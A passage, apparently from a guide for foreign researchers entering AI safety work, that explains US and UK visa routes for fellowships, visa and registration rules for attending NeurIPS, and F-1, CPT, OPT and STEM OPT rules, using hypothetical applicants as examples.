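A B-1 visitor may not take a salary from a US source for services connected with her visit, according to the copy of the fact sheet posted by AILA (2026). A US organization may give her an allowance up to the reasonable cost of travel, meals, lodging and other basic services. Universities and some nonprofits can also pay a visitor an honorarium. Stony Brook University's *B Visitors for Business or Pleasure* limits that exception to five institutions in six months and nine days at each, which is too short for a fellowship.

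According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows receive $19,200 over 12 weeks, and MATS separately provides travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. A fellow with $200 a week in other expenses would have $16,800 left at the end, so the money looks much more like pay than an expense allowance. MATS describes it as a private grant for independent research and an educational seminar, and one could argue that a grant is not a salary for services. But according to the US Forest Service's visa guidance, a B-1 visitor cannot receive payments from a US entity or work freelance.

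A fellow's research can also create a visa problem. According to West Virginia University's *B-1 & Visa Waiver (VW) Visitors*, B-1 visitors may do independent research only if it doesn't benefit a US institution, and the same limit applies to visitors who enter under the visa waiver. Published research can benefit anyone, so a useful result probably does not break the rule by itself. The risk is greater when a mentor at an AI company assigns the fellow part of the company's own project and the company keeps the code, because the fellow is then doing work the company might otherwise have paid an employee to do.

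It can be hard to call this research independent. At Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, host organizations pitch projects to fellows, who then choose one with their mentors, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Astra supports J-1 and F-1 status and does not mention the B-1.

Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* is closer to a business visit. Researchers continue their existing work from Berkeley for three to six months and get travel, housing and meals but no stipend. A researcher whose university in Brazil keeps paying her could plausibly do this on a B-1 visa, although Constellation offers visa guidance without naming a category.

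If a programme gets this wrong, the fellow bears most of the consequences. A border officer can send her home, and a traveller on ESTA gives up most rights to contest that decision. Unauthorized work can also count against her in later visa or green card applications.

### The J-1 route

A 2025 version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* directed foreign participants to enter as business visitors, either on a B-1 visa, which allowed up to 180 days, or with an ESTA, which allowed 90. A 12-week programme lasts 84 days, so an ESTA traveller had less than a week to spare. By November 2026, MATS was providing J-1 visas instead. It does not explain the change, but the J-1 largely solves the stipend problem because exchange visitors can receive money for the activity their sponsor has approved. The *Immigration and Tax Guidance* from MBL, a research laboratory in Massachusetts, also calls the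 J-1 the most appropriate visa for the laboratory's short courses.

A J-1 applicant needs a programme sponsor designated by the State Department. The sponsor may be a university or a specialist exchange organization rather than the fellowship itself. It checks that the fellowship fits a J-1 category and issues Form DS-2019. The fellow then pays a $220 fee for the government's tracking system, according to MUSC's *J-1 Sponsorship Application*, and applies for the visa. She also needs health insurance. MATS covers the cost of the visa. J-1 participants must take part full time, so MATS offers its part-time option only to people who do not need a visa.

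The main categories for a fellowship are:

| J-1 category | Who it suits | Maximum stay |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term scholar | Researchers on a brief visit | 6 months |
| Research scholar | Researchers on a longer project | 5 years |
| Student intern | Students enrolled at a university abroad | 12 months |
| Intern | Students abroad, or people who graduated abroad in the past year | 12 months |
| Trainee | Graduates with a year's work experience abroad, or people with five years' experience and no degree | 18 months |

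The category matters for anyone who hopes to stay on. A short-term scholar could finish the 12 weeks at MATS but would run out of time during a six-month extension in Berkeley. A research scholar could stay for both, but could not return as a research scholar for 24 months afterward. This bar cannot be waived, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's *International Exchange Visitors J-1 FAQ*. It does not apply to short-term scholars (National Academies, 2025). A newcomer hoping to do two US fellowships in a row should therefore ask about the category before accepting the first.

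A separate rule requires some J-1 visitors to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. They also cannot change to most other statuses from inside the United States. The rule can apply to any J-1 category, even after a 12-week stay. It covers visitors funded by the US government or their own, and the University of Southern Maine also lists funding from an international organization. It also covers visitors who come for medical training and those whose field is on the State Department's skills list, which names fields that particular countries need. The department removed Brazil, China and India from the list in December 2024, so fellows from those countries on private grants will usually not be subject to the rule.

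A person under the two-year rule can apply for a waiver. Usually, her home government writes a letter saying that it does not object. She can also apply if a US government agency wants her to stay, if she would face persecution at home, or if her leaving would cause exceptional hardship to a spouse or child who is a US citizen or permanent resident. The State Department makes a recommendation and USCIS decides, which can take months. Without a waiver, she can still apply for an O-1 visa at a consulate abroad.

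### Visiting or working in London

The United Kingdom has two main routes for short fellowships. One is the Standard Visitor route, which usually allows stays of up to six months. Since 31 January 2024, visiting scientists, researchers and academics have been allowed to do research. Some older descriptions of the rules are stricter. Glasgow Caledonian University's, for example, limits visiting researchers to activities such as gathering facts for a project related to their job overseas.

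Visitors to the UK cannot take a job or internship or work for a British organization. They generally cannot accept money from a British source beyond reasonable travel and living expenses. A professor from São Paulo who spends two months on her own research fits the rules easily. A recent graduate has a weaker case if she has no job, her mentor gives her a project and her programme pays her a stipend.

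Pivotal, a London fellowship in AI safety, nevertheless used the visitor route. Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information*, last updated in May 2024, told participants to enter as academic visitors and made each fellow responsible for getting any visa they needed. Pivotal expected that a return ticket would usually be enough to prove that a fellow would leave the UK. But it also lists flight and hotel bookings among the documents that are less useful in a visa application, so someone who needs a visa should bring stronger evidence, such as a letter from an employer approving time off.

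*Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) does not mention visas, so applicants should ask whether the 2024 advice still holds. The fellowship lasted nine weeks and paid £6,000 to £8,000, plus travel, weekday meals and, for fellows from outside London, £2,000 towards housing. Strong projects could get up to six more months of funding. A fellow who stayed in London for the full extension would exceed the six-month limit for visitors and generally could not switch to a work visa without leaving the UK.

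The other route is the Government Authorised Exchange visa, a temporary work visa for approved exchange schemes. UKRI's *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK* recommends it for short periods of training, research or fellowship. Fellows with a licensed sponsor can do the work and be paid for it. Universities can sponsor people directly, while smaller organizations usually go through the body that runs an approved scheme. Researchers from many countries, including Brazil and India, may also need an ATAS certificate, a security clearance for sensitive research subjects. Getting one can add several weeks.

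LASR Labs supports this visa for its 13-week programme, in which teams of three or four write a technical safety paper. The programme pays £15,000 and covers food and flights. GovAI offers its fellows a £12,000 salary and a three-month temporary work visa. A fellow would be unwise to come as a visitor when the programme calls the money a salary.

### What each programme offers

The entries below describe each programme's most recent published terms as of November 2026.

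| Programme | Place and length | Help for someone without work authorization | Other ways to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London, 12 weeks | J-1 for Berkeley, no visa support for London | Remote, case by case |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | United States, United Kingdom or Canada, 4 months | None, and cannot take part | Remote within those countries |
| Astra, run by Constellation | Berkeley, September 2026 to February 2027 | J-1, or F-1 with permission to work | London if already based in the UK; remote in rare cases |
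| LASR Labs | London, 13 weeks | Government Authorised Exchange | None listed |
| ARENA | London, 4 to 5 weeks | Pays visa costs, category not named | None listed |
| Pivotal | London, 9 weeks | Visitor route in 2024, arranged by the fellow | None listed |
| GovAI | London, 3 months | Temporary work visa | None listed |
| SPAR | Online, part time, 3 months | No visa needed from home | Fully remote |

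MATS does not provide visa support in London, so a place there works best as a fallback for people who already have the right to work in the United Kingdom. Someone who needs a British visa may have to find a lawful route alone, a few weeks before the start date.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the most restrictive of the eight, requiring even remote fellows to live in one of the three countries. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the program's work authorization rule was still in place in June 2026, and that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time job offers from Anthropic. Because Anthropic sponsors visas for full-time staff, it could hire a researcher from abroad whom it would not accept as a fellow. The next cohort was due to start in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

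ARENA pays no stipend, which removes one difficulty with a visitor visa. A participant still needs to know which permitted activity ARENA relies on, because British rules on short courses depend on who teaches the course and how long it lasts.

Foreign students already at US universities can join Astra using the work permission that comes with their F-1 status, if their university's international office approves. This can be much quicker than getting a J-1, because a student already in the country does not need another consular interview.

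### A Brazilian graduate with two offers

Beatriz has just finished a computer science degree in São Paulo. Her only passport is Brazilian, and she has no job to return to. On 10 November 2026, MATS offers her a place starting on 19 January, in either Berkeley or London. LASR Labs offers her a place in London starting on 11 January.

She needs a J-1 for Berkeley because Brazil is not in the Visa Waiver Program. She has ten weeks. If the sponsor takes three weeks to issue her DS-2019 and she gets an interview three weeks after that, she has four weeks left, including Christmas, for any further checks and the flight. The consular officer could also refuse her because she has little evidence that she will go home. MATS sometimes lets fellows arrive late, so she might not lose her place if the delay is short.

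The two-year rule probably won't apply to her, since MATS pays her from private funds and Brazil is no longer on the skills list. The rule could apply if a Brazilian government scholarship also paid for part of her stay, so she should check before accepting one.

She could reach London much faster for the MATS place. For a short visit, Brazilians need only an online travel authorization, not a visa. But she would have to show that she was a genuine visitor doing permitted research. MATS is an American nonprofit, so its stipend might not count as British pay, but she would still break the rules by doing work for a British organization. If her mentor works at a London company and the company uses her code, she should assume that she needs a work visa.

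LASR Labs gives her a clearer route. If its sponsor takes two weeks to issue her paperwork and the Home Office takes another three to decide, she would have the visa by mid-December, nearly four weeks before the program starts. Getting an ATAS certificate, if she needs one, could take up most of that time. Her application would depend mainly on the sponsor and the role, and less on her ties to Brazil.

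At $1.31 to the pound, the LASR Labs stipend is worth about $19,700, close to the $19,200 from MATS. But MATS provides housing, while Beatriz would pay about £5,700 for three months' rent in London at the £1,900 a month assumed earlier. That would leave her about $12,200, or $7,000 less than she would have in Berkeley.

That is a small sacrifice for a more predictable visa. We would take the LASR place unless she strongly prefers the MATS mentor, and we would not choose the MATS place in London without written advice from an immigration lawyer. The case for LASR is even stronger for Meera. She needs a visa even to visit London, so if a US consulate refused her a J-1, she would have to apply to the Home Office without MATS's help.

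## Attending a machine learning conference

Peer-reviewed work on AI safety mostly appears at machine learning conferences rather than in journals. Three of the largest are ICLR in spring, ICML in summer and NeurIPS in December. An author can submit a paper from any country but may need a visa to present it in person.

### What a researcher misses by staying home

Most accepted papers are presented as posters. The author stands beside her poster for a couple of hours and explains it to whoever stops. Some of those people know the subject better than the reviewers did, and may point out a flaw or an earlier failed attempt before she spends another six months on the idea. A recorded talk can reach more people, but it rarely leads to that kind of conversation.

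Companies also recruit during the conference. NeurIPS has an exhibition hall and a careers website, which NeurIPS lists as open from 1 September 2026 to 12 January 2027. A researcher in Bangalore who can't attend can still use the website, but she applies without having met anyone from the company. Safety researchers also hold their own meetings around the conference. For example, FAR.AI ran an Alignment Workshop in San Diego just before NeurIPS 2025.

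An established researcher can do without attending these conferences. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because US visas take him so much time, and that he didn't think any of these conferences were worth it (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*). A newcomer probably loses more by not attending, because she has fewer other ways to meet potential mentors and employers.

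### Registering, getting the letter and applying

NeurIPS 2026 has its main site in Sydney, from 6 to 12 December, and satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris, from 9 to 13 December. At all three, an attendee who needs a visa buys an in-person registration, requests an invitation letter, and then applies to the host government. For Atlanta, she must also return to the letter page and enter her visa application number. NeurIPS warns that skipping this step could affect her entry to the United States.

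To attend a conference in Sydney, holders of some passports can quickly get permission online through an eVisitor or an Electronic Travel Authority. Everyone else needs a subclass 600 business visitor visa. NeurIPS advises applicants to include proof of past foreign travel and of attendance at similar events, which a first-time author may not have.

An officer can still refuse an applicant who has an invitation letter. In *As Visa Difficulties Persist, Scientists Push for Change*, Zimmer describes Marina Dubova, a Russian undergraduate who applied for a visa to attend a cognitive science conference in Montreal. She sent her invitation letter, her research and a receipt for the $205 registration fee. Canadian officials refused her, citing her finances and limited job prospects in Russia. Her poster was due to be displayed at the conference without her.

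The 2026 calendar leaves little time for any of this.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until Sydney opens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | NeurIPS tells authors whether it has accepted their papers | 73 |
| 30 September | Authors' deadline for stating a preferred site | 67 |
| 6 October | NeurIPS tells authors which site they will present at | 61 |
| 20 October | Last day to apply for a visa and keep the late refund option | 47 |
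| 4 November | Deadline for a full refund | 32 |
| 6 December | Sydney opens | 0 |

Suppose NeurIPS accepted a paper from Meera's SPAR project on 24 September. She would wait 9 to 14 months for a US visitor visa interview, so she asks to attend in Sydney instead of Atlanta. NeurIPS strongly advises applying for an Australian visa at least six to eight weeks before travel. To apply eight weeks before the opening, she would need to file by 11 October, which gives her five days after NeurIPS confirms the site to register, get the letter and submit the application. Applying six weeks before the opening would give her 19 days.

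She could have gained a month by buying a ticket for Sydney when public sales opened on 3 September. If NeurIPS had rejected her paper or sent her to Paris, she could have cancelled the ticket for a full refund, but she would have lost the visa fee. Her visa application would also have been weaker, because the letter could not yet mention an accepted paper.

Researchers who submit workshop papers have an advantage with visas because they know the host country before they submit. On 10 August, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (NeurIPS, 2026) assigned 48 workshops to Sydney, 28 to Paris and 26 to Atlanta. Workshops had until 29 September to accept or reject papers, and NeurIPS warns that authors who wait for acceptance before applying for a visa will very likely not get a decision in time. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2025* gives the same warning for San Diego, so the warning may overstate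 the risk for Sydney and Paris. Applying early is still sensible, but it requires a conference ticket, and public tickets for Sydney and Atlanta had sold out by October.

### When the visa is late or refused

A NeurIPS attendee who is refused a visa before 4 November can cancel for a full refund. After that, the conference's *Registration Cancellation Policy* only allows her to switch to a virtual registration and recover the difference in price. To qualify, she must have applied for her visa by 20 October and either been refused or received no answer. She must claim by 20 December and prove when she applied. ICML's *Registration Cancellation Policy* had a similar rule in 2025, but it required a visa application before 24 April, about two months before the ordinary refund deadline, compared with 15 days at NeurIPS.

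If Australia has not replied by 4 November, Meera therefore has to decide that day whether to cancel the trip and get her money back, or keep waiting and risk paying for a virtual pass and any flight she cannot cancel.

The NeurIPS main track handbook requires each accepted paper to have at least one author registered in person, and a virtual pass does not count. If serious circumstances keep the authors away, they can find someone else to present. If no author registers and presents in person, NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke the paper's acceptance.

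A co-author is the easiest replacement. Under NeurIPS's *Author Registration*, each paper has one author place at its assigned site in Sydney or Atlanta, and if the person holding it cancels, a co-author can take it immediately. Someone outside the team isn't entitled to that place and, because no public tickets are left, would probably need to have a ticket already. Meera should agree on a backup as soon as she knows the site, preferably a co-author who can enter the country without a visa.

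If none of her co-authors can go, two rules conflict. A refund would turn her registration into a virtual one, but the handbook requires an author to hold an in-person registration even if no author can attend. She should ask NeurIPS in writing whether claiming the refund would endanger the paper. She can claim it until a week after the conference, so she has time to wait for an answer.

She can still upload a virtual poster and, by 13 November, a recorded talk. NeurIPS's *2026 Poster Information* recommends the recording but does not require it. Neither the virtual poster nor the recording replaces an in-person presenter.

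### Montreal, Vancouver and Addis Ababa

NeurIPS expected about 8,300 people in Montreal in December 2018. Two days before it opened, researchers from MIT and Oxford were still waiting for Canadian visas, and some had waited for months, as Schwartz (2018) reported in *Researchers still waiting on visas for one of the world's largest AI...* Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, gave up and asked a colleague to take over her talk. Natalia Efremova, a research fellow at Oxford, cancelled her trip as well.

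The government and the organizers disagreed about the cause. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said the immigration department did not get a list with dates of birth until 26 November, six days before the opening, although it had received about 7,000 names a month earlier. Without the dates, officers could not tell whether an applicant called John Smith was the John Smith on the list. Mike Mozer, a board member of the NeurIPS Foundation, said the foundation did not keep dates of birth or passport numbers, to protect attendees, and had told the government so. On 26 October, it had sent the government the information it did have. Neither account explains where the list with dates of birth came from.

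Missing dates of birth could explain the delays, but not why officers refused people they had identified but did not believe. Patrick Sikalinda, who co-founded an agricultural AI company in Zambia, applied to attend a small machine learning meeting at Google's Toronto office that same week. He had a letter from Google saying he would be in Canada for about four days, but officials refused him because they thought he would overstay.

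Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field, held a workshop alongside NeurIPS. Timnit Gebru, one of the group's founders, said that around half of the workshop's attendees had been denied visas for Montreal, compared with about three of 60 for Long Beach, California, the year before. The foundation's president told Schwartz that the conference did not track how many attendees had visa problems, so Gebru's figures are the best available for either year. However, they cover only one workshop and don't show the refusal rate for the other 8,000 or so people.

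NeurIPS moved to Vancouver in 2019, and Canada again refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend the Black in AI workshop.

ICLR chose Addis Ababa for its 2020 conference, partly because so many applicants had trouble getting visas elsewhere, according to Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher and one of the conference's founders. He described the visa process for Africans travelling to Europe, the United States and Canada as a lottery. Covid then forced the conference online, so the location's effect on African attendance is unknown. ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023. Rwanda gives visitors of every nationality a visa on arrival, so they don't need a consular interview.

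### Several sites in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS added a second official site in 2025. The main conference was in San Diego, and Mexico City had room for about 500 people, with priority for authors who could not get to San Diego, according to a summary on the research forum CSPaper. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers for its main track that year, so even with one author per paper, Mexico City could have hosted authors from fewer than a tenth of them. Some people the United States turned away would also have needed a visa for Mexico. Indian citizens, for example, need one unless they already hold a visa for the United States or a few other countries.

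Researchers in Europe organized a separate meeting, EurIPS, in Copenhagen in the same week. NeurIPS endorsed it, and ELLIS, a network of European AI laboratories, helped develop it. Authors, including those without a US visa, could show their NeurIPS papers there, but they still needed someone to present in San Diego or Mexico City because EurIPS was not an official site.

All three NeurIPS sites in 2026 are official, and *Navigating NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains how the conference would divide people among them. Before decisions came out, each paper's authors named one presenter and gave their preferred locations. If a site filled up, NeurIPS would draw among the authors at random, taking "necessity and preference into account". The announcement does not define necessity or mention visas in connection with it, so an Indian author facing a 14-month wait for a US visa interview could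 not be sure that NeurIPS would avoid assigning her to Atlanta. Authors cannot change sites after the assignment.

The announcement also ruled out changing the presenter. By October, NeurIPS had relaxed this rule and let co-authors decide among themselves who would use the paper's guaranteed registration. This helps anyone waiting on a visa, because the paper no longer loses that registration if one author is refused.

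It is unknown whether refusals have fallen, because as of November 2026 the conference is still a few weeks away and no refusal figures for it have been published. A fall would also be hard to interpret. Authors who expect a US refusal can now ask for Sydney or Paris and never apply to the United States, so refusals could fall even if consular officers treated applicants the same as before. It would be better to compare the share of authors needing visas who presented in person each year, which NeurIPS could calculate if it asked authors about visas when they registered.

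### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

In March 2026, NeurIPS came close to excluding some researchers at the submission stage, before they would have applied for a visa. In its handbook for authors, published on 23 March, NeurIPS said that US law prohibited its foundation from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it therefore could not accept these institutions' papers. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that this was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions.

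The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. The tool covers several lists with very different effects. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the strictest list, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Another list covers Chinese companies, including Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, that the US government links to China's military or surveillance industry. It mainly stops Americans from trading those companies' securities. By linking to the whole tool, NeurIPS barred companies whose papers it could lawfully publish.

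Chinese professional bodies responded within days. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it, the state-run Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The federation also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which many Chinese universities use in hiring and promotion decisions. The Chinese Association of Automation announced a boycott the next day and said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics also objected.

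On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an umbrella body for scientific societies, stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said it would not count papers from that year's conference as representative work in its evaluations. Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, although she had no ties to a listed institution or a sanctioned country.

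NeurIPS reversed the rule that same day, four days after publishing it. In an apology on the *2026 Conference* page, the organizers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said they had never intended to go beyond their legal obligations. The revised rule, in *Institutional Eligibility*, bars SDNs and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. Institutions on OFAC's other lists can submit.

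The revised rule still excludes some Chinese researchers, because the SDNs include 873 Chinese entities by Global Times's count. But it depends on affiliation rather than citizenship, so an Iranian or Chinese citizen at an unlisted university can submit. The correction came just over five weeks before the 4 May abstract deadline, early enough for authors at Huawei to take part if they still wanted to.

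The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that the fallout in China had persisted despite the apology and that Chinese scientists feared sudden exclusion from other international venues. The boycott could easily do more harm than the original rule to a Chinese doctoral student at an unlisted university, because the rule never applied to her but CAST's decision removed a possible source of travel money.

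Roudi thought NeurIPS should have stated in the handbook whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. OFAC has changed its position before. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, it reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. Others suggested moving the foundation out of US jurisdiction. The foundation must follow US sanctions because it is based in California, even if it holds the conference abroad. NeurIPS had already chosen Sydney as its main site when the dispute began.

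### Moving, splitting or going online

Moving a conference changes who has trouble with a visa. By 2018, many technology conferences had moved from the United States to Canada, which then refused visas to far more of the Black in AI attendees than the United States had. Moving a conference out of the United States also creates a problem for foreign researchers who already work there. Someone in Berkeley with valid H-1B status and an expired visa can safely attend a conference in Atlanta, but might be stuck abroad for weeks after one in Sydney. A country like Rwanda, which admits almost everyone, is the best choice on visa grounds, but the researcher in Berkeley could still have trouble returning to the United States.

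Holding a conference at several sites can serve both groups. It also helps with crowding, which is another reason to split NeurIPS, where submissions rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025.

The main objection to holding a conference at several sites is that it divides the community. In 2026 the three programmes overlap, and of the 13 invited speakers, six are in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta, according to the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026). Someone who goes to Sydney can hear fewer than half of them in person. The division harms recruiting and informal review more, because they depend on who attends the same site. If most Bay Area safety researchers choose Atlanta because it is closest, Meera could present in Sydney without meeting the people most likely to hire her.

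That is a serious drawback, but she could not have met them at a single site in Atlanta either, because she could not have got an interview in time. Having several sites is better for her than having one American site, and somewhat worse for Lukas, who can travel to any of them. We think that is a fair trade, provided each site is large enough to be worth attending.

Remote presentation requires no visa and costs very little. It is a poor substitute for the conversations around a poster, but it could protect the publication. NeurIPS could let an author with a documented visa refusal present by video instead of finding a stand-in. Authors who don't want to travel might look for ways to qualify, but requiring the refusal letter would prevent most of this.

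Settling the site earlier might help more than any of these. If authors who need visas could choose a guaranteed site when they submit in May, they would have seven months to prepare instead of two. But roughly three-quarters of papers are rejected, so many authors who applied early would waste a visa fee, and NeurIPS would have to hold places for people who never came. Some authors would still prefer that to finding out the country only 61 days before the conference starts.

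## Studying in the United States and staying to work

A US doctorate takes five or six years, but it can let a foreign researcher work in the country for up to three years afterwards without an employer-sponsored visa. About 67% of foreign students who finish a doctorate use this permission, according to *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), an analysis of government records by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration.

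Linh, a hypothetical Vietnamese citizen, started a computer science doctorate at a US university in August 2021 and expects to finish on 14 May 2027. The university issued her a Form I-20, which certified that it had admitted her and that she could pay for her first year. Her department's offer of tuition and a stipend was enough to prove she could pay. She then paid a fee for SEVIS, the government's student tracking system, and got an F-1 visa at a consulate. When she arrived, a border officer admitted her for "duration of status", which means she can stay as long as she follows the rules of her course and of any authorized work after it.

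### Work during the degree

F-1 students may work on campus for up to 20 hours a week in term and full time in the holidays, without applying to USCIS. Research and teaching assistantships count towards the limit, so a student with a 20-hour assistantship cannot take another campus job in term.

An international student needs curricular practical training (CPT), permission to do work that forms part of a course, for a summer internship at a safety organization. Students usually qualify after one academic year. Many universities let them register an internship for academic credit. An official in the international student office then adds the employer and dates to Form I-20, without needing approval from USCIS. A student who does 12 months of full-time CPT loses eligibility for post-degree practical training at that degree level, but three 12-week summer internships total only about eight months.

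In August 2026, the Student and Exchange Visitor Program (SEVP), the federal office that certifies schools to take foreign students, tried to restrict CPT. In two messages, it told schools to approve only training that a degree programme requires of all its students. Most computer science doctorates do not require an internship, so students like Linh would have lost the usual way to spend a summer at a safety nonprofit. *DHS signals heightened scrutiny of CPT programs as additional H-1B changes loom* (Mitropoulos and Richard, 2026) reports that SEVP also suggested individual school officials could face consequences for approving CPT improperly. The University of California, Irvine, stopped processing CPT for course credit, although students already in approved internships could continue.

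Four higher education associations sued, and on 17 November Judge Julia Kobick in Boston suspended the guidance nationwide while the case continues. She found that SEVP had probably acted unlawfully by changing course without explanation, since schools had treated elective internships for credit as CPT since 1991, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). As of 25 November 2026, the guidance is not in force. But the order does not require any school to resume approving these internships, and Irvine had not changed its process when New University's *Courts strike down international students’ stay cap, pause CPT limits* (2026) reported on the ruling.

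Students planning a summer 2027 internship should check with their school before accepting it. They should also keep the I-20, offer letter and job description, because USCIS may check their past CPT when an employer later files for an H-1B or green card.

### The first year after graduation

Optional practical training (OPT) allows students to work in their field of study for up to 12 months at each degree level. They can use some of it before they graduate, but most save it for afterwards. For OPT after graduation, students can apply from 90 days before their programme ends until 60 days after. The school recommends the student in SEVIS, and USCIS issues the work permit. Students don't need a job offer to apply, and they can change employers without a new permit. They have to finish the work within 14 months of graduating (Above the Law, *Imminent changes to international student visas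 will have major impact*, 2026), so a long delay at USCIS can leave them with less than 12 months to work.

OPT can also give people access to fellowships that do not sponsor visas. For example, it should satisfy Anthropic's requirement that fellows already have US work authorization.

Linh can be unemployed for at most 90 days in total during these 12 months. The count starts on the date her OPT begins, whether or not she has found work. If her OPT begins on 1 July and her job on 1 September, she has used 62 days and has 28 left for the rest of the 12 months. Work in her field counts as employment if she does at least 20 hours a week, and in the first year it can be unpaid if labour law allows that.

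A grant-funded independent researcher can probably meet these rules. Graduates may be self-employed during the first year if they work full time and hold any business licence they need. But the guidance is mainly about running a business, so a school official could reasonably doubt whether a research grant counts. Linh should settle this with her school before she turns down other work. She should also keep the grant agreement and a record of her research.

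### The STEM extension

Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can extend Optional Practical Training (OPT) by 24 months. The Department of Homeland Security proposed this length in 2015 to replace a 17-month extension, and added a formal mentoring requirement. Computer science degrees qualify, but philosophy and most public policy degrees do not, so many AI governance researchers get only the first 12 months.

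The extension raises Linh's total unemployment allowance to 150 days. If she used 62 days before her first job and lost that job in 2029, she would have 88 days left, more than the 60 an H-1B worker gets.

During the extension, the employer must also enrol in E-Verify, a free government system for checking that new hires are allowed to work. The employer and the graduate must complete a training plan on Form I-983, which sets out what she will learn, who will supervise her and how the employer will assess her progress. The employer confirms that it has the staff and money to train her, that she will not replace a US worker, and that her pay and conditions match those of similar US workers. If she leaves, it has five business days to tell her school. DHS may visit the workplace to check compliance.

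The STEM OPT training plan paperwork takes little time. PRIA's *STEM OPT Training Plan Paperwork Gets Extended Without Changing a Thing* summarizes official estimates of four hours for an employer to complete the plan and 45 minutes for the evaluations.

A very small nonprofit can meet these duties, because the rules set no minimum size. It needs a tax number, a payroll, and someone with the time and knowledge to supervise Linh. A director with one other researcher could manage this. If Linh founded the nonprofit herself, a colleague with real authority over her work would have to sign the plan and supervise her.

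An independent researcher cannot meet the requirements of the STEM OPT extension alone, because she may not sign the training plan as her own employer. A nonprofit could hire her with the grant money, but it would have to direct and assess her research as well as run the payroll. Someone who wants to live on grants can therefore count on only one year in the United States after graduation instead of three.

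### Linh's timeline

The dates below assume that Linh starts OPT on 1 July 2027 and later gets the STEM extension.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Enters the United States as an F-1 student |
| 13 February 2027 | Can first apply for OPT |
| March 2027 | H-1B lottery, if she already has a job offer |
| 14 May 2027 | Doctorate ends |
| 1 July 2027 | OPT starts |
| March 2028 | H-1B lottery |
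| 1 April to 30 June 2028 | Applies for the STEM extension |
| 1 July 2028 | STEM extension starts |
| March 2029 | H-1B lottery |
| March 2030 | H-1B lottery |
| 30 June 2030 | STEM extension ends |
| 29 August 2030 | Last day to leave or change status |

She has three chances at the H-1B lottery after she starts work. She can have a fourth if an employer registers her in March 2027, before she finishes her doctorate, for a job that requires only a bachelor's degree. If her doctorate were in philosophy and she had no extension, she would have only the March 2027 and March 2028 lotteries.

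Winning the H-1B lottery in March 2030 would still be in time. If her employer files before her work permission runs out on 30 June and asks USCIS to change her status, she can normally keep working until the H-1B starts on 1 October. The lottery matters much less if she takes a job at a university or research nonprofit that can file without it.

Some graduates who lose every lottery enrol in another degree that offers CPT from the first day and keep working for the same employer. Mondaq describes employers considering this "Day 1 CPT" as a bridge. This is risky because USCIS may later ask whether the graduate was really there to study.

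### The four-year limit on stays

On 17 July 2026, DHS published a rule to end duration of status. It would have admitted F-1 students and J-1 exchange visitors until their programme ended or for four years, whichever came first. Anyone who needed longer would have had to ask USCIS for an extension, with no appeal inside the department if officials refused. The rule would also have cut the time allowed for leaving after graduation from 60 days to 30 and restricted changes of course and second degrees.

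If Meera began a six-year doctorate in August 2027, she would have needed an extension in 2031, with two years of research to go. Many new graduates would also have needed an extension of stay, as well as a work permit, before they could start OPT. Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) warned employers to expect later start dates and gaps in employment.

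DHS said that fixed dates would give officers regular chances to catch fraud and security risks, and it cited a source suggesting that a doctorate takes four years. Universities submitted evidence that many take considerably longer. On 14 September, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV in Boston postponed it nationwide. According to the National Law Review, he found that DHS had dismissed the likely loss of students. He also found that the fraud and security cases DHS cited involved conduct that could occur well within four years, so a four-year limit would have done little to prevent them.

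The rule never took effect, and Saylor struck it down entirely on 16 November, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026), which follows the court record. The government had already appealed his September order, but the appeals court paused that appeal on 13 November to let him finish the case. El Cronista wrongly reported in November that the rule had taken effect on 15 September.

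DHS may appeal the final judgment as well. An appeal would not revive the rule unless a court suspended the judgment, as National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”* explains. DHS could also write a new rule with a better justification for fixed dates. Bringing back the restrictions on changing courses would be harder, because Saylor held that the law gives DHS no power to impose them.

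### The proposed OPT fee

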